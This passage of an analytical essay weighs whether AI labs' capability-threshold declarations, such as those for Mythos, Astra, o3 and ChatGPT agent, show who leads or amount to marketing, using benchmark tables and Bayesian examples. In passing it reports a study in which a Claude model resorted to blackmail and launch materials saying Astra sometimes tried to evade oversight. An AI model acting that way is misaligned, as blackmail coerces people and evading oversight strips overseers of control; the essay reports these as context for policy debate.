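But to know whether it is ahead, a developer also needs to know about its rivals' unreleased models, and it knows little more about those than anyone else does. When Anthropic decided on ASL-3 for Opus 4, it pointed to the model's improvement over its own Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI likewise compared Astra with its own Sol. The Mythos system card did include competitors, but R&D World notes that the main ones were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were already public. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks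 later, and neither company's system card compared the two models directly.

Two days after the Mythos announcement, Wiblin mentioned that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said his company was getting "similar results to Anthropic" with its own coding model. Altman had an obvious motive for saying so, but the AI Security Institute later found GPT-5.5 about level with Mythos at hacking, which fits his remark much better than it fits a six-month gap.

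### What a declaration costs

In a 2023 brief for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner describe four kinds of costly signal, all of which have rough equivalents here. A public promise to stop development at a certain level ties the company's hands. Money already spent on security is a sunk cost, while monitoring is an installment cost that the company keeps paying. A filter that blocks too much at first but becomes more precise is a reducible cost.

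The brief is about revealing intentions, as is *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which uses the same four types to model how a state could show that it would not abuse a decisive advantage in AI. A cost can show that a company is ahead only if it meets Spence's condition, meaning that a weaker developer would find it harder to bear. Some of the costs of declaring come closer to meeting this condition than others.

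Anthropic waited two months to sell a public version of Mythos, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. Wiblin called Anthropic's decision "quite a costly one for them". Anthropic's annualized revenue had just grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months, and he thought Mythos could push it into the hundreds of billions. But according to Ball, Mythos seemed to be about five times as expensive to run as Opus, and Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to offer it to everyone. The delay may therefore have lost Anthropic less revenue than Wiblin's estimate suggests.

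Delay is also a poor test of who is ahead. A developer with a six-month lead can wait two months and still launch four months before its rival, whereas one with a one-month lead would launch second. But a developer that is already behind has no lead to lose, and its model would have earned less in the meantime, so it gives up less than anyone by delaying to appear ahead.

Nine days after announcing Mythos, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and conceded that it was not as good as the model it was withholding. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 nevertheless beat OpenAI's and Google's current models on several important benchmarks. Anthropic could hold back its best model partly because its second-best was competitive. A weaker developer that did the same would have had no competitive model to sell, so restricting sales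 helps distinguish strong developers from weak ones. This doesn't help with Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, which went on sale the day their developers made the declarations.

OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would stop some businesses and agencies from doing legitimate work on their own defenses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Customers may tolerate this from the company that clearly has the best model, while a weaker company's customers can switch to something just as good. Filters are therefore harder for the weaker company to impose, at least if customers can tell which model is better. Even a strong company can restrict its model only so much. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it secretly made the model worse at helping people build advanced AI models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but *Behold Mythos!*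 describes sharp criticism from developers and researchers, and Anthropic quickly agreed to notify users.

OpenAI's figure of roughly 20% compares the computing power used for monitoring with what the monitored models use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, misread it as "a fifth of the machine". If the monitored models used 30% of OpenAI's computing power (an invented figure), monitoring would add 6% to the total. OpenAI also required most of this monitoring for training and tests of any model at least as capable as Sol. The declaration about Astra only extended it to other internal uses of Astra with tools, so OpenAI would have done much of the monitoring anyway. Because the computing power needed rises and falls with use, monitoring is not obviously harder for a smaller developer.

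California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose their assessments of certain risks, including cybersecurity. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This ban can make a declaration a more credible signal, because it creates a legal risk for dishonest companies but not for honest ones. A company would take that risk if it announced a finding that its own tests contradicted. Saying that it "cannot rule out" a capability is much safer, because it's hard to prove that a company had no doubts. The law also doesn't deter a company that is behind from making a truthful declaration.

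**Credibility.** In June 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* called the order "tantamount to a blanket ban", and the restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). People disagree about the cause. The forum post *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* gives one interpretation, that Anthropic suffered for having warned officials about its own models. If that is right, a declaration can hurt a developer more than any filter. But a ban would hurt a leading developer more than a weak one, because the leader has more business to lose.

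Some people doubt that warnings hurt the companies that issue them much. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* that organizations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity".

A demonstrated capability is better evidence of a developer's strength than a declaration. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing the thing it is supposed to indicate. A weak developer can copy a warning, a filter or a pause, but it would have much more trouble finding the 17-year-old flaw that Mythos found in FreeBSD, an operating system used mostly for servers, and building a working attack that gives complete control of the machine.

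### How far to update

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a declaration should change someone's mind. Suppose there are two developers, A and B, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be ahead. The observer also thinks that A would make a declaration with probability 0.6 if it were ahead and 0.3 if it were not. (All these numbers are invented.) Once A declares, the probability that it is ahead is

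(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.67.

In 200 such races, A is ahead in 100 and declares in 60 of those. It is behind in the other 100 and declares in 30 of those. A is therefore ahead in 60 of the 90 races in which it declares, or two thirds.

Now suppose A is a cautious company that declares whenever it can't rule out having crossed a threshold, so it would declare with probability 0.5 even when behind. A is then ahead in 60 of 110 declarations, or 55%, so a declaration barely changes the initial estimate.

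| Chance A declares if ahead | Chance A declares if not ahead | Chance A is ahead, given a declaration | Chance A is ahead, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The ratio between the first two columns determines how much a declaration reveals about who is ahead. In the third row, A declares almost every time, so observers learn nothing. OpenAI's High rating for cybersecurity came close to this once every new flagship model received it. In the last row, leaders are more reluctant to declare than followers, so a declaration is slight evidence that A is behind. According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), leaders might keep quiet because they lose more if a warning prompts a rival to speed up.

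The example also favors this view by assuming only two developers. With four developers equally likely to lead, the probability that A leads would start at 0.25, and the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 would raise it to only 0.40, so it would still be more likely that one of the other three was ahead.

Nobody can measure these probabilities directly, but past declarations offer a rough guide. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied higher tiers in 2025 without finding that their models had crossed the threshold, and Google later concluded that Deep Think hadn't. For precautionary declarations like these, 0.55 seems more accurate than 0.67. The September finding about Astra justifies a larger update, because a developer with a much weaker model would have struggled to produce the working attacks that accompanied it.

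### First to declare and first to cross

A model crosses a threshold when it gains the relevant ability, but its developer may not find out for weeks. The developer then runs more tests, holds meetings and decides when to publish. According to Ball, Anthropic had already had Mythos for about six weeks when he wrote about it. If one developer's model crosses in March and thorough testing takes three months, a rival whose model crosses in April can test quickly and declare first. A cautious developer can also declare before its model crosses the threshold, or declare for a model that never crosses it.

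Developers also use different thresholds. OpenAI was the first company to declare a model Critical in cybersecurity, but Critical is OpenAI's own tier, so no competitor was trying to reach it first. Five months earlier, Mythos had found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic, and had found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw without human help. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires a model to do much the same across "many" well-protected systems. Mythos might have met that definition, in which case Anthropic crossed OpenAI's threshold before OpenAI did. This is uncertain because some of the AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos lacked many of the defenses that real systems have.

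Even when the first company to declare really is ahead, its declaration doesn't show by how much, so people have to estimate the lead from other evidence. Chris McGuire, in the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming*, gave the United States about seven months to strengthen its defenses before China had a comparable model, basing this on how far Chinese models generally lagged. By May, Bessent expected similar "step function" gains from Google and OpenAI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said America's "commanding lead" was gone, three months after Bessent had said it would be very hard to catch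 up.

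## The view that the announcements are marketing

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Sam Altman, the head of its closest competitor, went on Core Memory's podcast *The Great Reset At OpenAI* and accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He said it was "clearly incredible marketing" for a company to announce that it had built a bomb and was about to drop it on people's heads, and then offer to sell them a shelter for $100 million. He also said that some people had long wanted to keep AI "in the hands of a smaller group of people" and could justify this in many ways. He conceded that some of the safety concerns were real.

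The price in the joke equals the value of the free use of Mythos that Anthropic had promised to organizations testing their software with it. Ingram reports in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that the company pledged another $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic was therefore giving access away at first, though software companies commonly use free credits to win customers.

Altman had an obvious reason to play down a rival's model. But many people who don't run an AI company, including some who took the danger seriously, also thought the announcement was at least partly an advertisement.

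### Fear as a way to win regulation

An older version of the charge is about laws. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. A large AI company can afford lawyers and safety tests that a startup can't, so it might gain from strict laws even though it has to obey them too.

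Sacks was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

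Anthropic does want regulation. In June 2026, Amodei proposed aviation-style regulation of powerful models, with compulsory tests and a regulator that could block a release. 量子位's *Anthropic CEO整天神神叨叨，投资人受不了了*, a Chinese report, notes that the proposal covered Anthropic's own models. This doesn't refute Sacks, because a rule that burdens every company can still hurt small ones most.

The Mythos announcement fits his theory less well. Brad Gerstner, who has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, argued on the All-In podcast that Amodei could have used the model to demand a government moratorium, but instead gathered about 40 companies to fix their software. Sacks partly agreed on the same episode, according to the transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026). He considered the Mythos warning "more on the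 real side", since a model that gets better at programming should also get better at finding bugs. But he still thought Anthropic had a "proven pattern of using fear" to sell its products. His favorite example was a 2025 study in which a Claude model resorted to blackmail. He said that Anthropic had prompted the model more than 200 times to get that result, and that nobody had seen such blackmail in the real world since. That isn't good evidence of deceit, because a test of whether a model can do something doesn't predict how often it will.

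His co-host Chamath Palihapitiya called it "mostly theater". He gave three reasons:

- A very skilled hacker could probably do the same things with Claude Opus, which was already on sale.
- If serious flaws were that easy to find, nobody could fix them all in the 100 days Gerstner had mentioned.
- Anthropic had left out the operators of nuclear reactors and the airlines, which it would surely have included if it expected a catastrophe.

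Only the first point bears directly on what Mythos could do. The others are complaints about the remedy, and a warning can be accurate even when the response to it is inadequate. Palihapitiya did have a point about repairs, since Schneier later noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that developers had patched almost none of the flaws the project had found.

### Experts who accepted the capability but not the alarm

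Bruce Schneier, a prominent security researcher, considered the announcement marketing but also took the threat seriously. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he called the announcement "very much a PR play" and said it had worked. He also wrote that the new models could build effective attacks without human involvement, and that the people who were panicking were right about the problem, even if nobody could predict the exact date. He objected that Anthropic had presented a general trend as something special about Mythos, noting that the security company Aisle had found the same flaws with older and cheaper models. But Aisle had given those models the faulty piece of code, often with hints, which made their task much easier than searching an entire program.

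The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, also argued that Mythos was a small step. Anthropic had already said that its earlier model, Opus 4.6, found more than 500 exploitable flaws, some decades old, and for Mythos the number was "thousands". On a well-known cybersecurity test, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos 83.1%, which Newport considered solid but incremental progress. By the same scores, Mythos failed about half as often, which sounds more impressive, so the scores alone don't show whether "step change" was an exaggeration.

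Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations, concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the hype about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He had hoped for a long list of bugs, but Mythos reported five "confirmed" security flaws, and his team agreed with only one, which it rated low in severity. He acknowledged that this was only one program and that Mythos might do better elsewhere. New flaws were unusually hard to find in curl because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months.

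Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that Anthropic's Mythos announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else", and that many of his colleagues thought Mythos was about what they had expected. He also said that security vendors and companies' own security chiefs have a "rational incentive" to point out how bad a new development could be. If he is right about that incentive, their warnings don't independently confirm what Anthropic said.

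### The GPT-2 precedent

Critics of Mythos often bring up GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and initially said was too dangerous to release. Amodei, then the company's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare, according to The Economist's *Mythical monster* (2026). The main worry was a flood of spam and misinformation. OpenAI released smaller versions over the following months and the full model before the end of the year. No disaster followed, and companies have since released far more powerful models. Palihapitiya called GPT-2 "a huge nothing burger" and thought Anthropic was using "the same playbook".

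GPT-2 is a good reason to doubt Amodei's forecasts, but it doesn't show that he was insincere in 2019, since people can be wrong about a danger without trying to sell anything. Ingram describes a similar false alarm in 1995 over SATAN, a network-security tool. One critic compared releasing it to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old".

The claims about the two models also differ. In 2019, OpenAI predicted what people would do with GPT-2. In 2026, Anthropic made predictions too, but it also reported specific flaws in named programs, which the programs' maintainers could check. *Mythical monster* recalls the GPT-2 episode and then says of Amodei's new warning that "this time, he might be right".

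### How a warning can sell a product

A warning that an AI model is dangerous can also advertise it, because the dangerous ability is often the one customers want. A model that can break into a bank's software can also help the bank repair it. In the video Anthropic released with the Mythos announcement, Amodei said the model was good at hacking "as a side effect of being good at code", so anyone who believed the warning had a reason to want the model for programming.

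The marketing explanation fits announcements about hacking, such as those for Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, much better than announcements about biological weapons, such as those for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, because few customers need a model that can troubleshoot a virology experiment. Even with biological weapons, a company might hope that people will take the danger as a sign of general intelligence. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine calls this "business negging", after the practice of making rude remarks to attract someone. Ingram quotes him as joking that Altman had raised OpenAI's valuation to $150 billion by telling people that nobody should allow the company to build its product.

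Restricting a product can make it look more desirable. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) reports that about 50 organizations got access to Mythos, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. Palihapitiya, who admired Anthropic's salesmanship, thought the approach produced "hyperattention and hyperusage". If Dean Ball was right that Anthropic was short of computing power, it would have had to ration the model anyway, and citing danger may have spared it the embarrassment of admitting the shortage. Both explanations could be true, and nothing public shows which one led to the restriction.

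The developer writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and announces the result. A cybersecurity specialist quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* thought the announcement "smells overhyped" because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model themselves. In May, Schneier similarly objected to the progress report on Glasswing because Anthropic "just says 'trust us'". The need to keep unpatched flaws secret partly explains why outsiders can't check the claims, but a company that was exaggerating could give the same reason.

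Companies tend to make these announcements close to a product launch or fundraising. Nolan reported that Anthropic began selling Fable 5 just over a week after it confidentially filed to go public. In September 2026, after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together, the investor Michael Burry said that an initial public offering needs hype, and that "we are so powerful we might be dangerous" is hype. Burry, best known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, also argued that a joint slowdown would benefit the companies already ahead. It would also give them an excuse if progress stalled, according to 梦瑶 (2026), in *A社"AI末日"资本黑手被揪出，炒作焦虑为IPO圈钱！难怪仇视DeepSeek开源*.

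The timing is weaker evidence of marketing than it looks. Safety frameworks require a company to assess a model before releasing it, so declarations would cluster around launches whatever the motive. These companies also release models and raise money so often that almost any date is close to a launch or a funding round. In August, 量子位 reported that some investors wanted Amodei to talk less about AI destroying the world and more about how it would make money. That counts against the idea that he was frightening people to please investors, though the same warnings could still have appealed to customers.

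### Benefiting from a claim and exaggerating it

A company's declaration that its model has crossed a capability threshold can be both true and good publicity, so showing that the company gained from it doesn't show that the company exaggerated. Similarly, the alcohol content on a strong beer's label is a warning that also attracts people who want strong beer, and the brewer has misled customers only if the beer is weaker than the label says.

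A company's motive still matters, because a warning that would benefit the company whether or not it was true is weak evidence. Newport advises discounting AI companies' claims "almost entirely" until someone independent has checked them. That is a reason to withhold belief, but accusing a company of exaggeration requires evidence that it said more than its tests supported, reported its successes and hid its failures, or left out conditions that would have changed how people understood the result.

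The critics have the most evidence for the last of these. Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, which Schneier lists among the "hair-raising anecdotes" in the announcement. Newport cites the researcher Philo Groves, who noted that the attacks worked only with certain common security features switched off, and that they built on flaws Opus had found earlier. Someone who hears about 181 attacks on Firefox will probably assume they work against the browser on their own computer.

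Some of the exaggeration came from outside Anthropic. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that "superintelligent" AI was arriving early, and that if a tool like Mythos became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group could hack major infrastructure. Anthropic had said that the consequences "could be severe", which is alarming but much less specific. A company can benefit from such coverage and has little reason to correct it.

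It is harder to accuse companies of exaggerating in precautionary declarations, such as those for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, because they claim so little in them. A company that only wanted to impress people would probably have made a stronger claim.

Defenders of Mythos also point out that Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) of about 245 pages with the announcement, which gave critics many specific claims to test, and that the company put off the revenue from public sales. Marcus suspected that the danger was overstated but still credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint".

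Exaggeration can also backfire. In June 2026, after someone found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic said the problem wasn't serious. Sacks replied on X that he found it hard to see how that could be true of a "cyber weapon", and that playing down the problem didn't fit Anthropic's brand as the AI safety company.

Marcus passes on a friend's view that real concern cannot be separated from fear-mongering used as marketing. That is probably true of motives, since nobody outside Anthropic knows why Amodei made the decision. Claims about capabilities are easier to check, because researchers can examine a flaw once developers have patched it and can test a model once it goes on sale.

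### OpenAI's own warning

Four months after Altman's remark, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity. The company had arguably copied Anthropic even before he spoke. Schneier wrote on April 13 that OpenAI had announced a model that was "just as scary" and wouldn't be released to the general public either, and he guessed that the company wanted some of the attention.

The Astra launch combined a warning with a sales pitch more openly than the Mythos announcement did. OpenAI welcomed the "AGI era", an era of AI with broadly human-level abilities, and introduced Astra as the world's most intelligent and aligned model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The company also said it had overtaken Anthropic. But the same launch materials said the model sometimes tried to evade oversight, as Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic.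 Read the caveat underneath*. In late October, Altman urged companies to protect themselves against AI security threats while OpenAI reported that GPT-6 had seen its "strongest adoption by far", according to Nagraj (2026) in *OpenAI's Sam Altman urges companies to focus on AI security threat*.

Altman may have seen how well Anthropic's warning worked and decided to do the same. Or OpenAI's tests may really have alarmed its staff, which would fit the pause in training and the working attacks it reported. If so, Altman would have to accept that a company can honestly warn people about a product it is about to sell, and he would need better evidence against Anthropic than that its warning was good marketing.

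## The view that a declaration is a precaution, not a ranking

Anthropic and OpenAI describe most of their declarations as decisions about which safeguards to use while they are still unsure what a model can do. Similarly, a doctor who suspects a serious infection may start antibiotics before lab results confirm it. If the companies' description is right, a declaration is weak evidence of who is ahead, and it's also a mistake to dismiss it as a boast.

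Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME's Perrigo that Anthropic had no proof of a danger but thought the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", and that in such cases the company wanted to "bias towards caution" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

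Caution also made commercial sense. Anthropic's policy did not allow it to sell a model that needed ASL-3 protections without them, so a company that waited for certainty might have to hold back a product while it built its filters. Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year, and Kaplan said, "We really don't want to impact customers."

But in the same interview, Kaplan said someone could try to make something like COVID with the model's help, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Most readers will remember this statement better than the caveat.

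OpenAI's message about ChatGPT agent was mixed too. The company admitted that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the High threshold, but Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2025) that without safeguards the model could "offer advice closer to a subject matter expert". In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran, of the biosecurity program at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI's caution and, in the same sentence, called the product "a significant leap forward" in AI capabilities, though OpenAI's own biology tests show a much smaller improvement.

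### ChatGPT agent and o3

The best evidence for the precautionary view is that OpenAI gave different ratings to two models with similar test results. In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini placed o3 below High in biology. Three months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which belongs to the same family of models, as High. The main results were:

| Test | o3 | ChatGPT agent | Human experts |
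|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage | No score given |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Above 40% | Above 40%, no better than earlier models | 40% on average |
| Fixing faulty laboratory protocols | 43% in April, revised down in July | Best of the models tested, but below 42% | 42% median, 54% consensus |
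| Practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% consensus |
| Ten biology questions that need a thorough literature search | 1.5 correct on average | 4 correct | No score given |
| Practice hacking exercises | Slightly better at high-school and professional level | Slightly better at college level | No score given |

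The protocol test shows that the High label depended little on any one score. In April, o3 scored 43%, just above the median expert, and OpenAI still rated it below High. OpenAI then did more to exclude answers that a model could have found online, which lowered o3's score. ChatGPT agent scored higher than the corrected o3 result but lower than the median expert. The o3 system card therefore reports a higher score than the ChatGPT agent system card, even though OpenAI declared only ChatGPT agent High.

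The clearest gain was on the ten literature questions, which came from SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risks. If every question were equally hard, a model that averaged 1.5 correct answers would get at least four right only about 5% of the time, so the gain was probably not luck. But SecureBio had deliberately picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which biased the comparison against o3. ChatGPT agent failed 15 hard virology questions that SecureBio had chosen the same way. It scored below o3 on two other tests, though the product seemed to change during testing and began to answer after about 15 seconds of thought instead of doing long research.

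SecureBio concluded that the agent performed about as well as o3, except on tasks that benefited from finding and combining many sources. On those tasks, it saw "some qualitatively new capabilities" that would be useful to an attacker. The agent could also handle background reading, experimental design and practical advice in a single request. So the new label reflects a real but fairly narrow difference.

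OpenAI argued in July that several small improvements can together take a model over the threshold. If so, the model that gets the High label need not be a larger step than the ones before it. OpenAI had also been expecting to use the label soon. In June, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company was "expecting some of the successors of our o3" to reach High, according to Fortune (2025).

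OpenAI also seems to have changed its standard of evidence. In April it concluded that o3 didn't reach the threshold, without explaining what result would have changed its mind. The blog post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* objects that o3's results "certainly don't seem to rule it out". In July, OpenAI applied the High safeguards because it couldn't be confident that the agent was below the threshold. If it had used that standard in April, it would probably have treated o3 as High too.

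But OpenAI didn't revise o3's rating. In August, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) still described o3 as below High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI researchers had trained gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company planned to publish, to be as dangerous as they could make it in those two areas. It still did worse than o3, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. A precautionary High rating for o3 would have weakened the case for release. OpenAI was therefore cautious about the model it was launching while treating a very similar one as a safe point of comparison.

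GPT-5 is another example, with more complete numbers. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable, and wrote that the model was still on the cusp. SecureBio ran five sets of biology questions ten times each, and o3 averaged higher than gpt-5-thinking on three of them. The largest gap was on a test about dangerous human pathogens, where o3 scored 58.3% and gpt-5-thinking 53.7%. On the test of rare expert knowledge where ChatGPT agent had done better, gpt-5-thinking led 47.6% to 44.1%. Ranking OpenAI's models by risk tier would have put gpt-5-thinking clearly above o3 in biology, which these scores don't support.

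### Three definitions of a dangerous biology model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds in mid-2025 for models that could help fairly ordinary people make biological weapons. The definitions sound alike but differ in almost every part:

| | Anthropic, ASL-3 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, critical capability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Attackers with few resources |
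| What it helps them do | Obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Create known biological or chemical threats | Cause mass casualties |
| How much help | Significant | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Significant, with a substantial increase in what the attacker can do |
| Compared with what | The tools of 2023 | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Not specified in the definition |

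The baseline year could easily change whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI compares a new model with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while Anthropic compares it with those of 2023, which include early chatbots like ChatGPT. Suppose novices can plan 15% of the steps to a weapon with the 2021 tools, 30% with the 2023 tools and 45% with a new model. (These numbers are invented.) The new model triples the 2021 score but improves on the 2023 score by only half, so if both companies consider a doubling significant, it crosses OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

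A model that was good at helping people build a radiological device, but useless for biology and chemistry, would cross Anthropic's threshold, which covers all four kinds of weapon, but not OpenAI's High threshold, which doesn't mention radiological weapons. Since April 2025 OpenAI has listed them only as an area for research, saying that much of the relevant information is classified and that materials are hard to get. Barak similarly told Fortune that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill.

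The size of the attack matters too. A model might help someone produce a known poison that could kill a dozen people. That would fit the wording of OpenAI's threshold but not Google's, which requires mass casualties. OpenAI's panel might still decide against a High rating, since its framework as a whole is about harm to thousands of people.

OpenAI's rating of o3 depended partly on who the model could help. The company found that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but OpenAI's High threshold covers help to novices. The Critical threshold covers experts only if the model enables them to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model that helps experts with known threats can therefore fall below both thresholds. OpenAI considered the risk limited because these experts already know a lot.

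### Causes other than a more capable model

OpenAI can't release a model rated High until its safeguards are good enough, so a High rating is much less disruptive once they are. It didn't have to produce a formal safeguards report for o3, because it had rated the model below High. By July it had the protections it wanted for ChatGPT agent. Nothing public shows that the readiness of its safeguards influenced either rating, but a company that has finished its filters has less reason to argue that a borderline model is safe without them. Later declarations are even less disruptive, because OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards.

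OpenAI's framework requires an assessment mainly when the company is about to release something, which can include a major new feature or the weights of an existing model. If two companies have equally capable models and one launches in March and the other in September, the first may well declare six months earlier. Critical ratings are less tied to launches because they also require safeguards during development.

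When OpenAI released o3, it noted that its long questions about biological threats were close to saturation, meaning that models did so well that the questions could hardly distinguish between them. By 2026 this problem was more widespread. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests, as earlier OpenAI models had. A developer with only such tests may have to declare that its new model has crossed a threshold even if the model is no better than the last one.

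Replacing an easy test also causes problems, because anyone who compares scores from different system cards could mistake a change in the test for a change in the models. OpenAI swapped its hacking exercises for harder ones in July 2025, and its models' scores fell by roughly 30–50%. In August, on SecureBio's advice, it switched a virology test from one correct answer per question to several, and the human score it used for comparison fell from 40% to 22.1%.

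The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, first used for o3, dropped persuasion as a tracked risk. A model extraordinarily good at changing people's political views could have received a risk rating under the old rules, but OpenAI now deals with that danger through its usage policies. Google's September 2025 revision changed its definition for biological and other weapons, so its alerts before and after that date don't measure quite the same thing.

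### How much "cannot rule out" reveals

These causes make precautionary declarations a poor way to rank companies, but they still contain information. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't need ASL-3, but three months later it couldn't conclude the same about Opus 4. It used the same policy and many of the same kinds of test for both, so the change is evidence that Opus 4 was closer to the threshold than Sonnet 3.7. Similarly, OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical in cybersecurity before it said it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra.

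A declaration is much less informative when the developer would have made it about any model. For example, Axios reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's standing policy was to plan as though each new model could be High in cybersecurity. The High rating for gpt-5-thinking is close to such a case, because OpenAI had already given ChatGPT agent the same rating and said it was mainly preparing for future updates.

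OpenAI's Astra model is the strongest case against treating precautionary declarations as routine. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and by September 1, after more tests, it had announced that Astra was.

Google reached the opposite conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, deciding by November 2025 that the model was below the critical level. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often a precautionary declaration turns out to be justified. The developers' actions at the time were a better clue than their wording. OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra, while Google released Deep Think with added protections. But these actions aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's rules for a Critical model apply during development, and Google's security already met the standard for the level in question.

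## Whether the declarations match independent tests

In biology in 2025, the first company to declare probably didn't have the most capable model. In cybersecurity in 2026, Anthropic and later OpenAI probably had the most capable models when they made their most dramatic announcements, although Anthropic's lead lasted only three to five months. Most of the evidence comes from outside organizations that gave the same tests to models from different companies.

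These testers aren't entirely independent. A developer decides who can test its unreleased models, and it often publishes the testers' results itself, in a system card that covers only its own products. To compare rivals, a reader must therefore take scores from several documents, and those scores are comparable only if the test hasn't changed between them.

### Biology in 2025

The most useful test for biology is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), because models from many developers have taken it. It has 322 questions about why a laboratory experiment went wrong. According to OpenAI, virologists with PhDs or working toward them wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a situation in the lab, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. With five statements there are 32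 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. The 36 experts who took the test averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%.

Götting and colleagues introduced the test in an April 2025 paper and reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the experts and better than the Anthropic and Google models in the comparison. That month, OpenAI rated o3 below High in biology.

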